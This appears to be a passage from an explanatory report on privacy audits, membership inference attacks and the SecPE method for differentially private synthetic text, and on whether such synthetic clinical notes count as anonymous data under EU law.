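In September 2026, Aketi, Ullah and Gade, researchers at Meta, published *Canaries in the Bank*, an audit designed for Private Evolution. It tests whether a server that follows the protocol can be used to detect that a particular user took part. The server has that user's texts and can replace 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes meant to attract the user's votes. About 100 of 1,000 users take part in each round, and the guarantee covers all of a user's data. The table shows the highest lower bound on ε that each attack established in one round, across five target users.

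| Probes among the candidates | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Exact copies of the target's texts | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Paraphrases chosen to stand out | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Random strings, for a target whose texts are also random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Theoretical limit | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Realistic probes also attract votes from other users, which hide the target's votes. Nobody else votes for random strings, so those probes come closer to the worst case that the noise has to cover. A real patient whose notes are unlike all the others might also get little protection from other users' votes.

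The gap for ordinary text may be smaller than the table suggests. When the candidates were closer to the private data, paraphrases reached 0.93 on the tweets. The paper also reports the value for the tweets without probes as both 0.25 and 0.48, so small differences between attacks mean little.

This attack matters to the clinic because its API provider writes the candidates and could plant probes among them. However, the privacy proof holds for any pool of candidates, including a malicious one. The provider would also see only which candidates won, while the server in the audit sees all the noisy counts. Aketi and colleagues used at least a million simulated trials for each comparison and consider such audits too demanding for routine use. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes an audit that needs only the released dataset, which would be more practical for a clinic.

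*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* tests attacks on the finished text instead of the votes. The researchers tested Aug-PE, private fine-tuning and EPSVec on four datasets, with 100 synthetic releases for each setting. They scored each target record in 32 ways, such as by shared phrases or close embeddings, and reported the best result. Fine-tuning without privacy leaked by far the most. On three of the four datasets, the attack on its text reached an AUC of 0.79–0.83 and found 34–61% of the records that were in the data, while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others.

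Aug-PE revealed much less, and noise made little difference. The best AUC on each dataset was 0.59–0.64 without noise and 0.58–0.63 at ε = 1. These figures probably overstate the risk, because the researchers picked the best scoring method after seeing the results. On the posts about drug side effects, they report an AUC of 0.63 at ε = 0.5. With Gaussian noise and δ of about 1/5,000, no attack in this test can average an AUC above about 0.57. Unless the software had a fault, the reported AUC exceeds that limit because of luck and choosing the best of many scores.

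The researchers also found that under differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, compared with the 10% expected if every record leaked equally. This difference could be due to chance, because each estimate used only 19 to 36 records. If 30 records had completely random scores, the top three would hold about 42% of the positive total.

There is better evidence that unusual records are at greater risk. In a separate test of private fine-tuning at ε = 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual posts than for randomly chosen ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24), with both groups compared against the same non-members. The researchers couldn't use traits such as length, unusualness or the number of names and figures to predict which individual records would be exposed. The clinic therefore can't make a release safe just by deleting the notes that look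 risky.

### Protecting only designated secrets

If most of a note is harmless, protecting all of it equally may add more noise than necessary. *Secret-Protected Evolution for Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SecPE, a method that protects only designated secrets. An attacker who would guess one of these secrets with probability p before seeing the output can guess it with probability at most r afterwards. With p = 1/10,000 and r = 2/10,000, for example, the output can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

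SecPE treats text without designated secrets as public and groups it into clusters without noise. It then moves the cluster centres slightly towards a random sample of the texts that contain secrets, and adds noise. The centres, rather than the individual records, vote for candidates, and larger clusters count for more. The sampling also limits the combined weight of all records that contain the same secret, so the method accounts for secrets that many people share.

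In a simulation with 8,000 records and 400 secrets, SecPE needed about a quarter of the noise that ordinary Gaussian differential privacy needed for the same limit on guessing. For 1.9 million Yelp reviews, counting the votes took 2.3 seconds per round instead of more than eight hours, but generating the text took as long as before.

SecPE's gains in text quality over Aug-PE depend on what counts as a secret. For medical abstracts, Wang and colleagues treated words of a certain frequency as secrets. At the strictest privacy setting, with GPT-2 as the generator, next-word accuracy was 29.2% with SecPE and 24.9% with Aug-PE. In a more realistic test, the secrets were 36 types of personal information in Yelp reviews, such as age and email address. Accuracy in predicting star ratings was slightly higher with SecPE at the strictest setting (63.5% against 62.4%) but lower at the next one (61.2%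 against 65.9%).

In exchange, SecPE gives up much of what differential privacy offers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conference poster that the change "weakens the privacy constraint". SecPE doesn't hide whether a person's record was in the data, and a record without a listed secret gets no protection. Its limit on guessing applies only to the assumed starting probability. If an attacker instead starts with a 10% chance of guessing correctly, Gaussian differential privacy with the limit above would keep that chance to at most 13.5%, but SecPE gives no guarantee in that case.

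SecPE's list of secrets is the main problem for a clinic. Jiang and colleagues found that the remaining text in de-identified notes can still identify a patient. A pregnant teacher with a rare blood disease might be identifiable from those three facts, which no list would include. SecPE suits data whose secrets are easy to name, such as account numbers or unreleased product names, better than it suits medical notes.

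### Is the dataset still personal data under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in its summary, *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). If the clinic were in the EU, it could therefore share anonymous synthetic notes without following the GDPR. The GDPR would still apply to making them, because that requires processing real patient notes, and to sending the real notes to an outside labelling or embedding service.

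The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, which follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The synthetic notes might be anonymous for the contractor but not for the clinic, which also holds the originals. The public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, and the final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion.

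No value of ε makes a dataset legally anonymous. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary, notes that the draft doesn't tell organisations when to use differential privacy or synthetic data, and that they will often have to assess each case separately. The type of synthetic data can also matter. *Synthetic data in medicine* (2025), a scholarly article on EU law, distinguishes fully synthetic, partially synthetic and hybrid data by how it is made and how easily it could identify someone.

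Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall, who took part in a 2026 legal study of synthetic health data, argue that such data can very often count as anonymous. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, they recommend judging what a realistic attacker could do, given the attacker's motive, the information available, and the time, money and skill an attack would need. This test is less demanding than differential privacy.

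A small ε for each patient would therefore support the clinic's case for anonymity, since it limits what even a well-informed attacker can learn. The clinic would also have to document the privacy unit, any use of the notes that ε does not account for, and who will receive the dataset. A guarantee for each note would be weaker evidence, because the law protects people and some patients have many notes.
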